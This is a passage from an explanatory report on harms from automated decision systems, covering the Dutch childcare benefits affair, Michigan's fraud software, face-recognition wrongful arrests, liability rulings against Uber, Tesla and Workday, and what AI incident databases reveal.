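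From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to help decide which applications to examine. The model had learned from past applications which ones were likely to contain errors. It scored each application, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand without being told what had raised the score. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using citizenship in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The Dutch case matched what critics of the 2010s had predicted much more closely than robodebt did, because the model learned from past cases, officials couldn't see why an application scored highly, and foreigners were treated as a greater risk.

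But the all-or-nothing rule that ruined people did not come from the model, and parents also came under suspicion in other ways. The complaints that first exposed the affair came from about 300 parents who lost their allowances after a fraud team targeted their childminding agency. Officials also ran their own searches by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

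Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation scheme, gives the latest detailed count. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the scheme had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. About 14,740 parents had failed a first, quicker check and were recognised only when staff looked more closely, which suggests that the total depends heavily on how thoroughly staff check. The count doesn't separate parents whom the risk model selected from those whom officials found in other ways, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm the model did.

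Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that, and total payments had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to an official answer published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). A minimum that high will exceed some people's losses, and in a letter published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government acknowledged that newspaper reports about possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament. But parents who lost homes or jobs may have lost far more than the average award of about €40,400, so the amount paid out is a poor measure of the damage.

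### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Like robodebt, it could spread the quarterly earnings an employer reported evenly over the weeks and flag someone for hiding income while on benefit. It then sent the person an online questionnaire. Many had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts, and if they did not answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the benefit back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

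For almost two years the software made many of these fraud findings with no human involvement. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and reversed 93%. It reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have involved different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. But wrongly accusing people of fraud 44% of the time is a serious problem with or without software, which suggests that involving staff didn't guarantee sound decisions.

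Michigan's figure is unusually informative because it is a true error rate, based on the state's review of a whole class of decisions, including those nobody had appealed. Australia never did such a review. Its government cancelled averaged debts wholesale because they had no legal basis, though some of the people affected may have been overpaid.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

The city of Amsterdam knew about the childcare affair when it began developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It took most of the precautions that researchers had recommended. The model used 15 factors, and the developers left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, paid for outside reviews, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

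The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, and men more often than women. Leaving out nationality hadn't removed the bias, because other factors can carry much of the same information. The developers then changed the weights of the past cases used to train the model, which largely evened out the errors between these groups in tests.

In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding real problems. The city dropped it at the end of the year, according to 2025 reporting by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

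The three-month pilot is weak evidence that fair models are impossible, and the bias in it may partly have been chance. The finding about usefulness matters more, because the city would have had little reason to keep Smart Check even if it had been perfectly even-handed. Amsterdam found this out before the model could do much harm because it ran a small trial and compared the model with its own staff. The Australian government also ran a pilot, but rolled robodebt out nationally without properly evaluating it.

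### Failures of policy or of algorithms?

Robodebt is arguably weak evidence about algorithms, because a clerk can divide a number by 26 on paper. From July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch, staff applied the same method manually to about 100,000 discrepancies, and those debts were just as unlawful. Likewise, the all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands came from officials and judges. Of Holmes's 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), only two deal mainly with automated decision-making. They call for a consistent legal framework, published business rules, a clear route to review, and a body to audit such systems. Most of the rest concern matters like legal advice in cabinet papers, the independence of government lawyers, the publication of tribunal decisions and the treatment of claimants.

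The objection is right about where the errors came from. Robodebt's income averaging was not learned from a dataset, and an audit for racial bias would have missed the problem, since the formula was equally wrong for everyone with an irregular income. An audit of the code might have missed it too. Glenn's investigation was in effect such an audit. He examined the business rules and concluded that the software followed them, but declined to ask whether the rules were legal.

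It is less convincing about scale. Under the old process, a false discrepancy was mostly harmless because staff had time for only 20,000 cases a year and checked those before sending a bill. Automation removed both the limit and the check, and the expected savings depended on removing both. A government could have hired thousands of clerks to send out the same unlawful debts, but paying them would have used up much of the money it hoped to recover. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, which was one reason it never made the expected savings.

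The critics of the 2010s could also fairly reply that algorithmic accountability was always supposed to include the people who use a system. The fired teachers in Washington whom O'Neil described were victims of a school district's policy as much as of a formula. But few of the critics foresaw how crude the software could be. Secret, self-learning models got most of the attention, while the largest documented harm came from a formula that anyone could have checked with a calculator if the debt notices had explained it.

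### Face recognition after *Gender Shades*

Early warnings about face recognition concerned the software itself. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

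| Product | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 paper | Darker-skinned women, 2018 paper | Darker-skinned women, 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The 2019 paper also tested products from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 23%. The companies named in *Gender Shades* had improved a great deal, while these two had error rates similar to those the named companies had before. This is fairly strong evidence that the warning made a difference.

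The 34.7% is an error rate for guessing gender, though people often quote it as the rate of false matches in police searches. Better evidence on false matches comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which tested 189 algorithms in 2019. When the algorithms compared two photographs to decide whether both showed the same person, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for African American and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In searches of police mugshots, black women had the highest rate of false matches, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any difference between groups.

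The software has improved enormously in NIST's continuing tests. By the mid-2020s, the best algorithms missed the right person in only about one in a thousand searches of a collection of 12 million mugshots. But those searches used good, front-facing photographs of people who were in the collection. A detective may have only a blurred still from a shop's camera, and the person in it may not be in the collection being searched.

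### From a false match to an arrest

In October 2018 a thief took five watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a still from the security video to the state police, whose software compared it with a large collection of photographs, including some from driving licences. Such software lists the most similar faces even if the right person is not in the collection. The list included an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a black man who had nothing to do with the theft, and an examiner passed it on as a lead.

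A detective then put Williams's picture in a lineup of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had not witnessed the theft, only watched the video, but she picked Williams. Police used her identification to get a warrant, and in January 2020 they arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When a detective showed him the still, Williams held it next to his face to show that it wasn't him.

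The lineup was meant to check the software's match independently, but it could not. Suppose a collection holds 10 million faces and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million to a given picture. It will return about ten innocent lookalikes even if the thief is not in the collection. The police then place one lookalike's photograph among five others that were not chosen for their resemblance to the thief. A witness who is asked which face looks most like the thief's will tend to pick the lookalike. That choice confirms the resemblance the software had already found, but adds almost no evidence about whether the two are the same person. Better software helps less than one might expect, because the innocent people it returns will look even more like the thief.

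Ordinary police work could have prevented mistaken arrests at several points. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition match to an old mugshot of her and after the victim picked her out of a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

### Fifteen known arrests

By June 2026, police in the United States were publicly known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after false matches. At least eight of the 15 were black, including the first six whose cases became public. About one in seven people in the country is black.

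Unequal error rates like those *Gender Shades* and NIST found may well have contributed to this pattern. But the New York Times reported in 2023 that Detroit's police ran about 125 face searches a year, nearly all of them on black people. Almost everyone wrongly arrested would therefore be black even if the software worked equally well on every face. These cases are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The distinction matters for the remedy, because more accurate software would not change whom the police search for.

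Detroit's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often searches lead to wrongful arrests. Three of the known cases came from the city between 2019 and 2023, when its police would have run about 625 searches, or about one known wrongful arrest per 200 searches. Detroit may be atypical, and it became famous for this problem because it had several cases. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the whole country, since most departments don't publish their searches.

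The number of known wrongful arrests is also a minimum. A case becomes public only if the person learns that face recognition was involved, which police often leave out of their reports, and can then prove their innocence and find a lawyer or reporter to take up the case. An innocent person with no alibi who pleads guilty to a lesser charge will never be counted. Case reports show clearly that a harm happens and how. The Williams case alone refutes the claim that a human check will always catch a false match. But a city council can't use fifteen such cases to predict whether the next thousand searches will lead to five wrongful arrests or none.

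Understanding how these mistaken arrests happen was enough for Detroit to change its police rules. In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition result or on a lineup that directly followed one. Police now need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person's photograph in a lineup. They had no such evidence when they put Williams's and Woodruff's photographs in lineups.

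The settlement's effect is harder to judge. All three of the city's well-known cases predate it, but at the old rate of three in five years, Detroit would have about a 30% chance of going two years without a new case even if the settlement had changed nothing. The settlement also required the police to audit their cases back to 2017 in which they had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Like Michigan's review of its fraud findings, the audit covers people who never complained, so it is more likely to find unreported wrongful arrests.

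## Court rulings on who is liable when an automated system does harm

The robodebt claimants and Robert Williams could sue a government. Responsibility is less clear when one company builds a system, another uses it and a person is supposed to monitor it. Scholars made two opposite predictions about such cases.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it. Matthias argued that nobody meets this condition for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because its makers can no longer predict its behaviour. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they do is nobody's fault. Philosophers revived the argument in the 2010s for autonomous weapons and driverless cars.

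The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expected people to blame the wrong person when an automated system failed. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system the operator barely controlled. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, even though a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

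A responsibility gap requires a serious harm that no maker, owner or user could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Court judgments are imperfect evidence of such a gap. A court can make a brewery pay for an exploding bottle however careful the brewery was, so an award of damages doesn't prove that anyone deserved blame. A claim can also fail for lack of proof even though somebody was at fault. A moral crumple zone requires that an operator with little real control took the blame while somebody with more control escaped it.

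### Probation for Uber's operator

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The plea agreement also allowed the offence to be reduced to a misdemeanour.

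Uber faced no criminal charges, as Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) notes. It settled privately with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and no court examined its decisions.

Vasquez's case fits Elish's prediction about moral crumple zones mainly because she was the only one prosecuted. She had more control than Elish's definition allows, and she deserved some of the blame. She had a brake pedal and was paid to watch the road, and investigators concluded that she could have avoided the crash by doing so. But Uber had weakened the car's automatic braking and left her to watch the road alone. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, nevertheless described her as if she had been driving an ordinary car, saying that whatever the technology, safety "must always be a driver's first priority".

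### One-third of the fault

In a Florida case, a jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's estate, and their case against Tesla went to trial in 2025.

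Under Florida law, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs said that the car lacked three features: geofencing that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera that would have checked that he was watching the road, and better automatic braking that would have reacted to a vehicle outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

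The jury agreed and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the company's total to roughly $243 million.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame, that the car had no defect, and that the company had not acted with the reckless disregard for life that punitive damages require. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

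Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

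In the Chamber's brief, business groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. Uber had delayed its car's braking because of a similar worry. The argument is reasonable for automatic braking but weaker for geofencing and a camera that watches the driver, both of which Cadillac had offered in a driver-assistance system since 2017. It is still uncertain whether either feature would have saved Benavides, since McGee was pressing the accelerator and might have reached for his phone in any car.

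If the verdict stands, it will be good evidence that courts don't always put all the blame on the nearest human. The jury still assigned McGee two-thirds of the blame, but he had far more control than the operators Elish described. The case is weaker evidence against Matthias, because the jury could hold Tesla liable for what it could predict about drivers, without deciding whether it could predict what its software would do.

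### Suing the software company

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without success. He sent one application at 12:55 am and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggested that no person had read it. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

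In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Mobley's main claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to. US employment law forbids this in many cases but mostly regulates employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin rejected that defence because the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview.

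At the hearing, Lin asked about an invented vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor wasn't liable either, nobody would be. Lin wrote that this was "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". She added that a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent if the employer uses the program to sort applicants by birth date and then rejects everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

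Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that Workday could be liable if Mobley proved them.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It was open to applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's software had allegedly failed to recommend since September 2020. Headlines such as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* made this sound more final than it was. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the first stage requires little more than plausible allegations that the applicants faced the same policy. The only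 direct consequence of preliminary certification is that those applicants receive notice of the lawsuit. Once both sides have gathered evidence, Workday can ask the judge to break up the group.

Mobley and three other named plaintiffs later added claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Workday objected that many applicants lived outside the state, but on 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the claims could go ahead because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. Lin removed two claims that the plaintiffs had added without permission, including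 one that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools in its own hiring.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that they did and told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions. The age claim could fail without a ruling on that question. Workday argues that federal law protects employees but not job applicants from unintentional age discrimination, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts in other regions have agreed. Lin did not, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

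More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs now also want to represent wider classes of applicants. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject that request and break up the collective, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on the classes is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

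### A hundred rejections prove very little

Mobley's own history can't show whether Workday's tools had a disparate impact. If every application had a 1% chance of leading to a job, regardless of the applicant's age or race, and 1,000 people each sent 100 applications, about 366 of them would get no job. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how the tools scored large numbers of applicants and who those applicants were.

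Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes how a magistrate judge refused two of the plaintiffs' requests for evidence in May 2026. One request was for the data from Workday's own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected this data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the tests publicly.

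The second was data about the people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain this data from its customers on demand, so she couldn't order the company to hand it over. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work out a solution. She also ordered Workday to produce official reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

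Workday could waive its privilege and publish the tests. Its refusal doesn't prove that the results are bad, since a waiver could expose other legal advice. But the order gives companies a reason to have their lawyers run bias tests, which Maatman and his colleagues, who advise employers, recommend. Researchers had spent years asking companies to audit their software. A private audit may well improve a product, but it doesn't help an applicant prove discrimination.

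### Who answers after an incident

Lawsuits show only what happens to the few people who get to court. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked at a wider range of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm or near-harm involving AI, which then held 962 incidents. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports in which a developer or user of the system responds to the incident.

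Only 48 incidents had a report with this tag, and only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. (The paper gives the total number of tagged reports as 163 in one place and 64 in another.) Many of the rest described actions by victims, parents or legislators. In others, a company answered a journalist's question by blaming somebody else. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the tool themselves.

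Not knowing who was behind a system does not seem to be the main reason for missing responsibility, since companies that both built and ran their own systems did not respond most often. They accounted for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of these were deepfakes, and the responses came from people who wanted something done about them.

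These figures are better evidence of publicity than of liability. The database depends on English-language news, the editors didn't look for responses systematically, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to say nothing. Tesla crashes account for 41 of the incidents, and the company's denials did not prevent a $243 million verdict in Florida. Still, the study is decent evidence that companies seldom volunteer an explanation, even when the public knows whose system it was. Richards and her colleagues found almost nothing in the five official statements about what the companies had learned or would change.

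### New liability laws in Europe and Britain

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with the problem of proof. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what the law would cover. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

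The EU passed a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states have to apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants have to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

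These rules would help someone like Angulo but not someone like Mobley, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone. The EU kept this reform, which covers harms that are usually easy to see, and dropped the one that would have covered a biased rejection. European job applicants can still use existing discrimination law, which in many cases moves the burden of proof to the employer, but only after the applicant obtains enough evidence to suggest discrimination.

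Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to outlawing the moral crumple zone. For each car that the government authorises as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must still respond if the car signals them to take over. The company also commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. A 2018 act makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving car, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the software or a sensor was at fault before they get paid.

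However, the immunity from prosecution would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Uber's car was an unauthorised prototype with a safety driver, and Autopilot requires constant supervision. The act protects people who are allowed to stop watching the road, so it does not cover those Elish worried about most, whose job is to keep watching a machine that almost never requires them to intervene.

Some US states are extending liability, while others are trying to limit it. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have defined "agent" to include someone who uses an automated system to do work that employers traditionally do. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

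### Has ordinary law coped?

Lin thought there was no need to wait for new legislation, because Congress had anticipated the problem when it included agents in the definition of an employer. Chang (2026) develops this view in *Algorithm as Agent*, arguing that staffing agencies and recruiters have long faced liability as agents and their industries have not collapsed. Liability depends on which person or program has the power to decide. If recruiters almost never override a program's recommendations, its vendor is an agent even though a human formally makes the decision. An employer that downloads an open model and runs it alone has delegated nothing to the model's publisher, so the employer is liable.

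Chang's evidence that the law has settled on this answer is weaker than it appears. Chang cites agreement among Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers, and describes them as independent. But the regulators finished their text after Lin's 2024 order, and Mobley's lawyers already had her rulings when they wrote their latest complaint. No appeals court has yet reviewed her use of the agency theory. Even so, the cases support the basic point that old laws can apply to new systems. Neither Lin nor the Florida jury needed a special law for AI, and neither found that the software had acted on its own.

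The cases also support the opposing view, that victims win only if they can prove what a system did. In the Florida case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Few victims can count on that kind of help, and the robodebt claimants needed a royal commission's documents to win their second settlement. Mobley has no such documents so far, and the parties in his case are still arguing over who has to provide them.

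The two views are compatible, because the first is about legal rules and the second is about evidence. So far, getting evidence has been a bigger obstacle than the rules. This differs from the problem Matthias described, since somebody often knows, or could find out, what the system did. The number of successful lawsuits, like the number of known wrongful arrests, is a poor guide to the total harm, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a program scored them.

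Even strong cases take years to resolve. Vasquez pleaded guilty more than five years after the crash. The Florida verdict came more than six years after Benavides died, and the appeal has further delayed a final outcome. Mobley's lawsuit will be four years old at the hearing planned for March 2027, and some of the tools it now covers belonged to another company when he filed it. Chang expects the case to take a few more years to reach a ruling on whether the evidence justifies a trial.

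Settlements are quicker and guarantee victims payment, but they usually leave the public without a finding about what went wrong. Until the Florida trial, no federal jury had reached a verdict about a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Tesla had settled many earlier lawsuits over its driving systems or had them dismissed. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. If it had accepted, Angulo and Benavides's family would have their money by now, but no jury would have decided whether Autopilot was defective.

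## Recorded AI incidents compared with lists of expected harms

Public incident databases cover many more AI harms than court cases do, and researchers have used them to check lists of expected harms against recorded incidents.

### How an event gets into a database

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database, which Richards and colleagues used to study how companies respond to harm. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named people had sent 84% of them, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors happen to read about an incident and send in the article. Editors then decide whether the incident qualifies and group reports of the same event. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Many entries lack labels for the type of harm (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and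 colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*), so researchers usually sort the incidents themselves.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile a larger collection. A news service supplies clusters of related articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant news. By mid-2026 the collection listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. But the software only groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so one death can be counted as several incidents if newspapers return to it later. The collection also includes general articles about dangers. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained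 after they removed the duplicates and general articles.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best combined total: 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. It merges these two collections with a third and excludes duplicates and OECD entries in which no harm had occurred. About two-thirds of the incidents came only from the OECD's collection.

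Any such total depends on what the editors count as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database includes alleged harm and near misses, such as Uber's test cars running red lights. A single car misreading a stop sign can count as one incident, and so does the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the compensation scheme has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. The editors find it hardest to record harm spread thinly across a whole society, such as the effects of recommendation software, because there may be no identifiable victim. If filter bubbles had done serious damage, that damage could easily be missing from the database.

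Press attention skews the record further. Someone has to notice a harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep evidence and tell a reporter. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a US chatbot's shocking answer has a good chance of getting into a database, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English will probably never appear in one. The databases are therefore weakest at recording the less visible, statistical unfairness that most worried the critics of the 2010s.

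### Why a total is not a rate

Recorded incidents can increase because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because reporters have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues separate these possibilities for driverless cars, where official crash reports reduce the influence of the press. Reports of crashes with injuries or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The mileage is a rough estimate, partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements, but only a large error would reverse the result.

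Nobody publishes how often people use most other systems, and even the number of victims can be very uncertain. For example, the AI Incident Database had 21 entries from 2025 about investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people). Depending on how one reads them, these entries describe between 23 and 970,166 victims.

Official reporting won't fix this soon. Laws in the EU and California require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will follow in 2027, but none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

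### What developers and researchers listed

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the harms in the AI Incident Database with two lists of risks, one from developers and one from researchers. The developers' list came from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, each with an optional documentation page called a model card. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were blank templates. The other sections mentioned risks 37,401 times. For the researchers' list, a team at MIT had collected 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. Rao and colleagues sorted the risks and 869 recorded incidents into the same seven categories, using a language model for much of the sorting. The table shows four of the categories.

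| Category | Developers' list | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37%, compared with 24%). The clearest omission was malicious use, which developers rarely mentioned in any form, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of all incidents.

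These percentages are a poor test of foresight. A researcher who lists fraud as one of ten dangers isn't predicting that it will cause a tenth of the harm. Both lists also date from 2024, when newspapers were already reporting deepfake scams. The developers' percentages count every copy of a text, although only 2,672 cards had a risk section of their own, so a few popular texts are counted many times. The comparison does show which risks developers thought worth mentioning, and they seldom mentioned criminal uses of their models.

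Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' emphasis on social and economic harm as forward-looking, because such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news. That may be right, but the incident data would look much the same if the harm never came. This problem affects one of the field's oldest worries, labour and automation. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) covered it as one of four areas, along with bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. A company that quietly stops hiring junior staff because software does their work won't appear in an incident database, so employment statistics are a better place to look for this kind of harm.

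### Harm to people who never used the system

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, has changed who gets hurt. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from two human-edited databases. Two of the researchers recorded who suffered in each incident, what the harm was and what had gone wrong.

Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, or 40%. False statements by the software, often called hallucinations, contributed to 56. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake video. By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm was unintended and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but some of it could come from the method, since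 the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents.

The 40% probably overstates the true share, because reporters like to cover deepfakes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed the worst when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered. In one case a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they counted this as a serious harm without knowing whether the dog could have recovered.

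In this comparison, only one harm was missing from the earlier lists. Several magazines stopped accepting online submissions because they had received so many poor AI-written stories. This harm is minor compared with a wrongful arrest, but it is hard to prevent because no single sender does much damage.

A large share of the recorded incidents involve malicious use, which fits poorly with the idea of algorithmic accountability. Critics in the 2010s mostly had in mind agencies or companies that used software to make decisions about people. A deepfake victim has no decision to appeal. The culprit may be an anonymous stranger with a free program, and the company that made the program may never learn of the case.

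### What companies tell their investors

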